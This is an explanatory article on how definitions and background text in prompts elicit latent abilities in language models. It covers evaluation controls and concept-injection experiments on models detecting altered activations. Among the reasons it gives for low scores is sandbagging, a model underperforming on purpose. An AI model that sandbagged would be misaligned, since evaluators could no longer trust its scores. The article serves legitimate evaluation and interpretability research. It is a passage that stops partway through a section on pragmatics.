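# Abilities that language models show only when the prompt names or defines a concept

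## What a definition in a prompt can do, and how to tell whether the ability was already there

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use it by writing a prompt, which is a question or an instruction, often with some background. How well the model does on a test depends heavily on the prompt. A model may fail a set of questions in their plain form but pass the same set once the prompt names, defines or explains the concept they depend on. The definition may have taught the model something, or it may have brought out a latent ability, which is one that the model has after training but does not use under the ordinary prompt.

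*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) uses a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names on an attached list, Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under this definition, the distributor does not have to report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when given only the reporting clause and right once the prompt included the definition. The definition gave the model a relevant part of the contract that it had not seen, so the improvement is not evidence of a hidden ability. However, a model that already had the needed knowledge but failed to use it would also have answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

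### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system can do from what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky made this distinction for knowledge of a language in 1965, calling the underlying capacity competence and its expression performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate it without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can be competent but perform badly, like an anxious student who knows the material but fails the exam, or perform well without being competent, like a student who passes by cheating.

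A language model can fail a test of an ability it has. The test may also require some other skill. To answer "which of these two sentences is better English?", a model has to handle a question about grammar, while the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences may already favour the correct one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes to look for competence in those probabilities and to treat the prompted answers as performance. Limits on computation also matter, because a model that must answer at once does worse on many problems than the same model writing out its steps. Millière and Rathkopf add that memorised answers can override a general method that the network also contains. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains the well-known failure to count the letters in "strawberry" by noting that the word may reach the model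 in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which give it no direct access to the individual letters. A model may also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

For these reasons, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that passing a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failing one does not set an upper bound. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores below what it can do because the test did not bring the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method shows when elicitation is complete.

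That argument can go too far, because if every failure could count as under-elicitation, no test could be evidence against an ability. *Deflating Deflationism* offers a more useful rule, which is that we may still credit a system with a capacity after a failure as long as some plausible explanation of the failure is better than the simple one that the system lacks the capacity. The chunking of "strawberry" meets this standard, but a vague suggestion that a better prompt might exist does not, and it becomes weaker each time a different prompt also fails.

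Good scores need the same care. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some strong models do reasonably well on an ordering task within a limited range of complexity but fail to master the whole family of such tasks. So if a model passes twenty questions with a definition in the prompt, that shows only that it can answer those questions with that help. Whether the score reflects a general ability is a question of what psychologists call construct validity, the link between a test score and the capacity it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, observes that researchers who test language models have largely ignored psychology's standards for establishing this link.

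The definition of competence also has an important gap, because it doesn't specify which conditions count as "ideal." They can't include every condition, since a prompt that contained the answers would then make every model competent at everything. A definition in the prompt reveals an ability if it removes an obstacle to using that ability, but not if it does the task for the model.

### Four roles of a definition

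A definition can supply information the model lacks. For example, a model that has never seen the list of names in Exhibit A can't work out who is on it, however well it reads contracts. The gain from adding the definition shows that the model can apply a definition, which is a different ability from knowing the concept.

A definition in a prompt can clarify which task is meant. Suppose a model has to mark news reports that describe a protest, and one report describes a labour strike. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, point out that one widely used definition of protest excludes labour strikes while another explicitly includes them. Whether the model is right to mark the strike therefore depends on which definition is used. If its score rises once the prompt includes that definition, the earlier score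 was lower because the question was unclear.

A definition in a prompt can cue knowledge the model already holds. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that language models have a loose parallel to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which the network stores a fact but the question alone doesn't trigger its recall. Cues are hard to study because a cue also gives information about the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) use the example of the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics. Someone told that its name starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. They therefore compared the correct opening with a wrong one of the same type that the model had rated about equally likely, such as "L" for London. If the cue only gave information, a model should treat both alike. The four models in this comparison continued the correct opening more confidently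 in 60 to 67 per cent of questions, where chance would give 50. This is evidence of stored knowledge, but not strong evidence for any single question.

A definition in a prompt can change a model's default behaviour. A model may be able to do something but ordinarily not do it, or deny that it can. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), eleven models mentioned the influences on their answers 20.7 per cent of the time by default and 100 per cent of the time when explicitly told to. A model that always reports an influence would also reach 100 per cent, so such a result should be checked against prompts that contain no influence. In another case, a model almost never reports tampering with its internal state (a 0.3 per cent chance of "yes"), but the chance rises to 39.9 per cent after it reads a document about introspection.

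A definition reveals a latent ability only when it cues that ability or changes the model's default. If it supplied information, the model lacked something it needed, and if it settled what the task was, the plain prompt had never clearly asked for the ability. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) drew an earlier version of this distinction for worked examples in prompts. In task recognition, the examples help a model identify a task and apply what it learned in training, while in task learning the model picks up a new rule from the examples themselves. Recognition alone gave respectable scores even with no correct labels in the examples, but only learning improved with larger models and more examples.

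A one-paragraph definition can play several roles at once. The experimenter can't tell which from the score alone, and has to vary the paragraph to find out.

### The definition effect and the recovered share

Write A(x) for a model's accuracy, the share of items it gets right, when the prompt contains x. The definition effect is

D = A(definition) − A(no definition),

with the same items on both sides. The controlled version puts matched filler, irrelevant text of the same length as the definition, in place of the bare prompt:

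D(controlled) = A(definition) − A(matched filler).

A filler control is worthwhile because even meaningless text can change scores a great deal. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted rows of dots or number sequences between question and answer, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent. The extra positions gave the model room to compute. The same filler placed before the question did not help. Other filler lowered scores. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced accuracy on multiplication to near zero. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a long stretch of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems lowered one model's accuracy from 73.8 to 64.0 per cent and halved the length of its reasoning. Filler should therefore match the definition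 in position and style as well as in length.

Filler that lowers accuracy makes the effect of an added statement larger when measured against filler than against the plain prompt. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave 14 models everyday questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to be present. They compared a prompt that stated the requirement with one that had a neutral sentence in the same place. All 14 models scored lower with the neutral sentence than with the plain prompt. Llama-4's accuracy was 0.792 with the plain prompt, 0.632 with filler and 0.926 with the requirement stated, so the effect was 0.134 against the plain prompt and 0.294 against filler. More than half of the larger figure comes from the filler lowering accuracy. Neither baseline is the true one, so a careful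 study reports both.

A further measure asks whether the model could have provided the definition itself. The experimenter has the model write a definition without seeing the source, puts that text in the prompt, and tests again. The recovered share is

R = (A(self-written) − A(no definition)) / (A(definition) − A(no definition)).

A share near 1 means that the model's own definition helps about as much as the source's, which suggests that the content was already in the network. A share near 0 suggests that the source supplied something the model lacked. On Wu and Xiao's synthetic questions, which depend on a made-up company vocabulary, accuracy was 0.699 with no definition, 0.966 with the source definition and 0.708 with a self-written one. The share R is therefore 0.009 / 0.267, or about 0.03, as expected when the meanings exist only in the source.

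An R near 1 or near 0 does not prove whether the model already had the concept. With R near 1, the self-written text may have helped only by giving the model more room to compute, as the dots did, or by making clear which task was meant. With R near 0, the model may have the concept but state it badly, as a fluent speaker may be unable to state a rule of grammar. It may also give a correct definition of the wrong sense of the word. A model that can define a concept correctly may still fail to use it. In *CORE* (2025), models that had just failed a mathematics exercise could usually recite the definition of the concept behind it.

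The ratio is also meaningless when D is zero and unstable when D is small, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It also doesn't show how many gains and losses cancel out. In Wu and Xiao's test, the self-written definitions corrected 86 errors and turned 79 correct answers into errors, so they changed many answers for a net gain of only 7.

### Control conditions

No single comparison separates the four roles, so a thorough experiment runs several versions of the prompt on the same items.

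| Condition | What the model gets | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | The plain question | The ordinary score |
| Name only | The concept's name, unexplained | Whether the name is cue enough |
| Full definition | The name and the source's definition | The whole gain |
| Matched filler | Irrelevant text of equal length in the same place | Whether extra words alone move the score |
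| Self-written definition | The model's own definition, written without the source | Whether the model already held the content |
| False definition | The right name with a wrong definition | Whether the model applies the text or goes by the name |
| Invented name | The true definition under a made-up name | Whether the text suffices without familiar associations |
| Paired items | The definition, plus a near-identical item where the concept does not apply | Whether the model discriminates or just favours one answer |

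How much a definition adds to a bare name depends on the material. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had the small model Mistral-7B sort political texts into categories and scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Replacing category names with full definitions raised the score only from 0.394 to 0.404 on sentences from party manifestos, but from 0.449 to 0.548 on reports of political violence in Pakistan. Naming a concept can also do little even when the model knows it. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) describes models that count structures in diagrams by laboriously listing them, although a theorem offers a shortcut. Naming the theorem barely helped on most tasks. The models had trouble carrying out the method, but they did know the theory, since they picked the right complexity class 96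 per cent of the time when asked to classify the problem before writing a program.

Giving the model false definitions tests whether a definition's content matters. If a wrong definition under the right name raises the score as much as the true one, the gain comes from the name. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the definitions among the category names and checked whether the answers followed the names or the definitions. A drop in score is harder to interpret, because the model may have applied the false definition or only been distracted by it. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of distraction in which the model o3-mini had started a proof correctly but, after the prompt offered it an unrelated theorem, abandoned the approach and produced an invalid argument.

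Invented names avoid the associations of familiar words, which can mislead a model. Without definitions, Wu and Xiao's models made more errors on common words with new meanings than on invented words. A separate problem is that defining a hazard may make a model answer "hazard" more often, which raises its score wherever the hazard is present. Pairing each item with a version that lacks the hazard can reveal this bias. When Li and colleagues rewrote each of their scenarios so that the hidden requirement no longer applied, Llama-4's accuracy on the plain prompt fell from 0.792 to 0.505, because much of its earlier score came from a habit of choosing the cautious answer.

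Wording adds noise to all of these comparisons. When Mamaev and colleagues paraphrased a definition without changing its rules, between 1.4 and 22.2 per cent of a model's labels changed, depending on the concept and the model. If a definition has only a small effect and was tested with a single wording, the effect may be due to that wording.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In this made-up example, an experimenter collects 100 short arguments that commit the regression fallacy. They credit some cause with a change that chance alone would tend to produce, because extreme results are usually followed by more ordinary ones. The experimenter pairs each argument with a sound one that has almost the same wording. In the plain prompt, the experimenter asks whether the argument contains a mistake.

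| Condition (invented data) | Correct on the 100 fallacies | Correct on the 100 sound twins |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 40 | 90 |
| Name only | 58 | 88 |
| Full definition | 76 | 84 |
| Matched filler | 44 | 90 |
| Self-written definition | 67 | 86 |
| False definition | 33 | 89 |
| Invented name | 70 | 85 |

On the fallacies, D is 76 − 40 = 36 points and the controlled effect is 76 − 44 = 32 points. The recovered share is (67 − 40) / (76 − 40) = 0.75. On the sound twins, the definition lowers accuracy by 6 points, so the model has become somewhat more likely to report a mistake. Accuracy averaged over both halves still rises from 65 to 80 per cent, which a mere shift towards answering "yes, there is a mistake" would not produce.

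The name alone brings half the gain, though it explains nothing, and the model's own definition brings three quarters. Both results suggest that the model already knew something about the concept. But the name also narrows the question. "Is there a mistake?" could refer to a factual slip or a rude tone, and the name specifies what sort of mistake to look for. A prompt that asked about errors in statistical reasoning, without naming the concept, would show how much of the name's 18-point gain came from clarifying the task. With an invented name, which gives the model no familiar word to aid recall, the definition still raises its score to 70, so the definition might have taught the concept to a model that lacked it. The model most likely had the ability already, but the definition was good enough to have taught it anyway, and the data can't show how much of the 36-point gain came from recall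 and how much from learning.

The small sample also limits what these scores can show. With 100 items, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 7 points if they are treated as independent, so the 4-point gain from filler may be due to chance. R would have been 0.61 if the self-written score had been 5 points lower, and 0.89 if it had been 5 points higher. If that score had been 42, R would have been 0.06, and the effect of the name would be the only evidence for stored knowledge.

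### Evidence from inside the model

All of these measures rely on the model's answers. Researchers with access to the network itself can look for a concept more directly.

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from those numbers, such as whether a hidden requirement applies to the question. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model, and that a model may not use the information a probe can read.

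To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers can copy activations from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, after a probe could tell with 88 per cent accuracy whether the hidden requirement applied. They took activations from a prompt that stated the requirement and put them into a run that did not, at the layer where the probe worked best. The model's preference between the two answers hardly changed. Researchers can also add a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model towards a chosen concept, to the activations. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made their steering vectors by contrasting the activations for "Please talk about" some concept with those for "Please talk about anything".

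Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can bring out abilities that no prompt does, but because it changes the model, it may have taught the skill, just as a definition in a prompt might. It may also teach something the experimenter didn't intend. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on three sets of labelled political texts, all six resulting models stuck more closely to the original meanings of the category names, and only one became reliably better at following the definitions in the prompt.

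## A model that detects changes to its own activations after reading about introspection

In February 2026, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues published an experiment in which a model began to report that its internal state had been tampered with after it read about introspection. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a freely downloadable model for programming tasks. Unlike in most tests of a definition effect, the added document could not have given away the answer. The model was asked whether the experimenters had altered its activations on that run, and the prompt was worded the same whether they had or not.

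### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published online in October 2025) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models. Lindsey added steering vectors for concepts such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an "injected thought", after explaining in the prompt that a researcher could inject thoughts this way. With the vector added at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models reported an injected thought.

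Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. A model that has already started talking about the injected concept, such as bread, could infer from its own words that something is wrong, without any access to its activations.

The explanation in the prompt mattered in these trials too. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

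Researchers call this ability introspection, in a narrow sense. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use the term for an accurate report about an internal state, where the report depends on that state and an outsider could not make it from the conversation alone. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

### The experiment step by step

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector was still active while the model answered, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed it beforehand. Their protocol relies on the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for each word or piece of a word and reads them when it processes later text.

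1. The model processes an opening message, which describes the experiment, and a fixed reply consisting of an empty pair of braces. Meanwhile the researchers add the steering vector to layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers.
2. They remove the vector. Only its traces in the stored results remain.
3. The model processes a second message, which asks "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?", and the start of an answer, "The answer is".
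4. The researchers read off the probability that the next word is "yes". The model never writes any text of its own, so it has no odd output from which to infer an injection.

They repeated this for nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music), with ten vectors for each, and compared the results with runs that had no injection. The prompt says that injections occur on half of the trials, but later it says that a concept "has been injected into this message". That sentence appears in both kinds of run, so it can't explain a difference between them, but a model that took it literally would always answer "yes".

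The researchers paired each of four descriptions of the intervention with each of six background documents, which gave 24 prompts. One description was accurate. In another, they falsely stated that they had fine-tuned the model's weights. In a vague one, they mentioned only an undisclosed way of making a concept more salient, and asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient right now. In a poetic one, they asked whether anything was "echoing".

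The documents were:

- no document at all;
- an introspection document;
- placeholder Latin of the same length, as matched filler;
- a poetic text about salience and attention;
- a cheerful text about gardening;
- a short history of introspection in human psychology.

The introspection document first tells the model that it may have heard it cannot introspect, "but this is incorrect". It then explains how later positions in a text can use stored results from earlier ones. It also reproduces the abstract of Lindsey's paper, including the finding that models can sometimes detect injected concepts.

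### The main result

With the accurate description and no document, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. With the introspection document, it was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The researchers combined the two kinds of run into a balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each:

½ × [P(yes, injection) + P(no, no injection)] = ½ × (0.399 + 0.992) ≈ 0.696.

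The same calculation without the document gives 50.1 per cent, and a model that always answered "no" would get 50. The definition effect is therefore about 19.5 points. With the accurate description, no other document took the model above 57 per cent, so the effect is at least 12 points when measured against filler. Almost all of the errors at 70 per cent accuracy are missed injections. The model misses three in five and hardly ever reports one that did not happen.

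The document did more than make the model readier to say "yes". It raised the odds of a false alarm about fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent. The same fourfold increase under injection would have raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3 to about 1.2 per cent, but it rose to 39.9. The poetic document did simply make the model readier to say "yes". With the accurate description, it raised the probability of "yes" to 47 per cent without injection, and injecting a concept then lowered it.

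The average of 39.9 per cent may not hold for concepts in general. The same team (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues) says in a summary on the forum LessWrong that it picked the nine concepts from a longer list partly because the model detected them well.

### Could the injection simply push answers towards "yes"?

Steering disturbs a model, which may make it less sure of any answer, including a confident "no". To check for this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the same concepts before unrelated questions. When the answer was plainly yes or no, as in "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. They also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size. Averaged over 16 prompts, random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

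The first of these controls is weaker than it looks, because a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.001 per cent will stay near zero even after a large rise in the odds. vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post on the same model, contains figures that allow a fairer comparison. With the introspection document in the prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" on the unrelated questions from 0.001 to 0.005 per cent, roughly a fivefold rise in the odds. On the question about injection, the probability rose from 0.76 to 53 per cent, about a 150-fold rise in the odds. Without the document, it rose on that question only from 0.15 to 0.52 per cent, about three and a half times. A general tendency for injection to favour "yes" could therefore account for the small rise without the document, but not for the large one with it.

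Injection also shifted the answers to four other questions, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", on which the correct answer is "no" but the model was unreliable. These answers shifted by up to 25.8 points with the accurate description, and under several prompts they shifted more than the answer to the question about injection itself. The largest shift on the injection question, 39.1 points, came with the introspection document. Injection evidently does sway answers the model is unsure of, but that explanation fits the main result poorly. With the introspection document and no injection, the model was sure of its answer, giving "yes" a probability of 0.8 per cent.

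### The logit lens

If the model can detect an injection but ordinarily answers "no", some trace of the detection might be visible before the final layer. The logit lens is one way to look for it. A language model uses a fixed matrix to convert the last layer's activations into scores, called logits, for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would have produced if processing had stopped there. It needs no training, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the task itself. Its results can still be misleading, because earlier layers may not represent words in the same way as the last one.

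In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the researchers injected concepts into layers 21 to 42, but the probability of "yes" did not differ between injected and uninjected runs until about layer 48. The gap was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability under injection came close to 100 per cent. It then fell sharply over the last two or three layers. The vgel.me post reports some rise in "yes" at similar depths without injection, so the evidence is the gap between the runs rather than the probability of "yes" alone.

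Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who are sceptical about what models detect, found the same fading in much larger models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they examined trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B had denied an injection that did take place. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in uninjected runs, but it dropped again in the late layers. Injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions with an obvious "no" answer, so a general push towards "yes" probably didn't cause the rise.

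However, an injection readily leaves a trace that a probe can read, even in a model that cannot report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish copies from every stage of training. After 8.4 billion words or word pieces of training text, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1 per cent. In the finished base model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant, the probe scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. Before any training, when the weights were random, the probe scored 37.2 per cent.

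A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing and has no latent ability to report on itself, so a probe's success can't establish that a model has this ability. The logit lens result is stronger evidence because the signal is the word the model would need to answer correctly, but it doesn't show that the final layers are suppressing a finished judgement. The most important evidence is that changing only the prompt made the model's output depend on the injection.

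### Other prompts and other models

The introspection document helped in one corner of a much less tidy set of results.

| Model | Description of the intervention | Document | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Accurate | None | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Accurate | Introspection | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | False (fine-tuned weights) | Introspection | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Vague | None | 68 |
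| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Vague | Filler | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Accurate | None | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Accurate | Introspection | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | False (fine-tuned weights) | Poetic | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Accurate | None | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Accurate | Introspection | 37.9 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored highest on the vague question with placeholder Latin. Every document improved the score on that question, but none did so more than the Latin. Compared with this control, the introspection document had zero or negative effect. The Latin may have helped because the researchers inject the concept throughout the opening message, so a longer message has more positions that the injection can affect. But the same Latin had only a minor effect with the accurate description, so length can't be the whole reason.

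The vaguely worded question may also be easier. A model could answer "yes" to "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" because the added concept is influencing its processing, without detecting that anyone interfered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this. The 84 per cent result is therefore not clearly a better measure of the model's ability to detect changes to its activations than the 69.6 per cent result.

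Qwen2.5-72B gained more from the introspection document than the smaller model did, but the document's content hardly mattered. With the accurate description, every document, including the gardening text and the Latin, brought it to between 79 and 94 per cent. Another team, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), had found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in their setup. The two teams injected concepts at different points and worded their prompts differently, so the results don't contradict each other. The earlier failure still looks like under-elicitation, because the model could do a closely related task once a few paragraphs of almost any text preceded the question.

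Llama-3.3-70B did well with the plain prompt but much worse with the introspection document, which raised its false-alarm rate to 97 per cent. Its balanced accuracy of 37.9 per cent implies that it answered "yes" in about 73 per cent of the injected runs, so it reported injections more often when there were none. The document may have biased the model towards answering "yes". An evaluator would have underestimated Llama by using only the introspection document, and both Qwen models by using only the plain prompt.

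The replications on the two larger models used three vectors per concept instead of ten, but the added sampling error can't explain the difference between 75 and 38 per cent. No single prompt in the study was best for all three models.

### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

A model might detect that something is unusual without access to the injected concept. To test for such access, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of the nine concepts, reshuffled on each trial, and read its choice at layer 62 with the logit lens. They then calculated mutual information, which measures how much the choice reduces uncertainty about which concept they had injected. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits and guessing would give 0. With the accurate description, adding the introspection document raised the figure from 0.61 bits to 1.05.

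Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the introspection document, the model chose "programming" in 99.7 per cent of the trials in which that was the injected concept, but it also chose "programming" in 43 per cent of all trials. It chose "love" in only 38.9 per cent of the trials where that was correct, but this was eight times the rate at which it chose "love" across all trials. It almost never identified cats or bread. Different prompts worked best for identifying the concept and for detecting the injection. The poetic description with the history of human introspection gave the highest mutual information, 1.66 bits, but detection under that prompt was at chance.

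Lederman and Mahowald argue that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities, and that detection gives the model no access to the content. They injected 821 concepts and let the models answer freely. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. If detection gave the model access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept. Correct answers also came later in the response than wrong ones, by about 30 words when the injection was at layer 35. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but at the later injection layers the model mentioned the right concept far less often. They conclude that the model first registers a disturbance and names the concept only later, once continued steering has pushed its words towards it.

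Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that injection easily produces false claims. At one setting where detection was strong, Qwen3-235B claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of coherent answers, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection in some other model as in itself. But at some layers it detected injections in itself at a higher rate than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still accept that the effect is real.

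The list experiment is hard for their account to explain, since a pure alarm signal could not pick out one concept from nine. They answer that the experiment shows only that the injected concept persists in the stored results, where later processing can use it, not that the model recognised the concept as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on what the experiment shows.

Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect an intervention or just something unusual. In the usual design, the only unusual trials are the ones with altered activations. The researchers added trials without injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which could tell injected runs from normal ones, often classified these trials as injections too. They still failed to tell the two apart when given a separate answer option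 for manipulation through the text. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could pass the original test with a rule as simple as reporting an alteration whenever its activations exceed a certain size.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues fairly reply that a strange prompt also changes activations, so a model that confuses such a prompt with a direct change to its activations may have access to its state but be mistaken about the cause. They have not tested whether their own signal distinguishes the two. For the question of elicitation, much of this dispute is about what to call the ability. A general sense that earlier processing was abnormal is less than rich introspection, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could act on it with one prompt and not with another.

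### Where the default "no" comes from

Two studies of the mechanism suggest how a model could hold the relevant information and still give the wrong answer. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a set of internal features in Gemma3-27B that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injected concept activates many other features, which each contribute weak evidence and suppress the "no" features. When the researchers reset the "no" features to their uninjected values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

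In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three smaller models to say at which of ten positions a concept had been injected, or to answer "none". One group of components affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two others in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to its state without the injection, the models tended to answer "none" even when the others still carried the correct location.

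Training as an assistant may have taught the models to deny having internal states. Macar and colleagues tested a version of this idea by removing the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a single steering vector on 8,000 examples of correct answers, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training data, without adding false alarms. The second result is weaker evidence of an existing ability, since the examples could have taught part of the skill. But one fixed vector has little room to encode a new procedure, and the model still detected injections at much the same layers as before.

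Assistant training did more than add a denial. Before it, Gemma's base model answered "yes" in 42.3 per cent of uninjected trials and about 40 per cent of injected ones, so it could not tell them apart. Lindsey's tests of base Claude models gave similar results. In a version of OLMo, Macar and colleagues found that discrimination first appeared after preference optimisation, a stage of training that contrasts better answers with worse ones. These models therefore had no working yes-or-no detector for later training to hide. Rubin and colleagues' base model could say which sentence had changed, but that question doesn't require a threshold for deciding whether anything changed at all.

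### A definition, permission or a lifted denial

The introspection document is not a definition in the ordinary sense, and its technical content seems to matter little. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did better when the document came with a false account of the intervention than with the true one, and Qwen2.5-72B did about as well with a text on gardening. The other documents failed with the smaller model, so the introspection document's effect there was not due merely to its length or friendly tone. Precise instructions may have helped somewhat. In the vgel.me post, misstating where the injection took place lowered the rate of "yes" answers under a "cat" injection from 53 to 22 per cent and raised false alarms from 0.8 to 3.3 per cent.

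If permission means only a greater willingness to say "yes", it describes what happened to Llama-3.3-70B, and to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the poetic document. A weakened denial better fits the main result, where the document made the answer depend on the injection. Something in the model may hold the answer at "no" until the evidence is strong enough. A text that weakens it could let a real signal through while leaving uninjected runs almost unchanged. This would also explain why the vague question needed no introspection document, since it doesn't mention injected thoughts and may never trigger the denial. But helpful-sounding text can also make detection worse. Macar and colleagues found that a prompt hinting at what an injection might be like lowered detection in both of their models and increased false alarms.

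The document most likely changed a default, in the sense used for definitions. If so, the ability was latent in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, though it may be only an ability to register that something was abnormal. The idea that this default was a trained denial is still a guess, because the evidence for such a denial comes from Gemma and a few other models, and nobody has checked whether the document acts on the same features in Qwen. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest the most direct test, which is to run their protocol on base and assistant-trained versions of the same model. If the base version detected injections without the document, later training would have suppressed the ability. If it answered "yes" whether or not there was an injection, as Gemma's base version did, the detector and the habit of saying "no" would probably have developed together.

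## Understanding implied meaning better when the prompt summarises a theory of it

Like the introspection document, a summary of a theory of conversation can go into a prompt without giving away the answer to any particular question. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested whether such summaries help language models work out what speakers mean but do not literally say. A summary of one theory raised the scores of all six models, by up to 9.6 percentage points. They suggest that the summary led the models to recall and use what they already knew about conversation, which would make the ability latent, but their control experiments make that explanation less certain.

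The questions come from PRAGMEGA, a multiple-choice test. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) had used it to compare earlier models with 374 people. Each question gives a short story and four or five readings of what a character said. One reading is correct, at least one is literal, and the others are distractors. Sato and colleagues used 520 questions: 125 on irony, 100 each on indirect requests, polite deceit and metaphor, and 95 on remarks that openly break a rule of conversation. These probably come from only about 104 stories, because Hu and colleagues made five versions of each item by shuffling the answers.

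### Two theories of implied meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating, which he called the cooperative principle. Cooperative speakers follow four maxims: they give as much information as needed and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and are clear and orderly (manner). When a speaker plainly breaks a maxim but still seems to be cooperating, the listener looks for a further meaning that makes sense of the remark.

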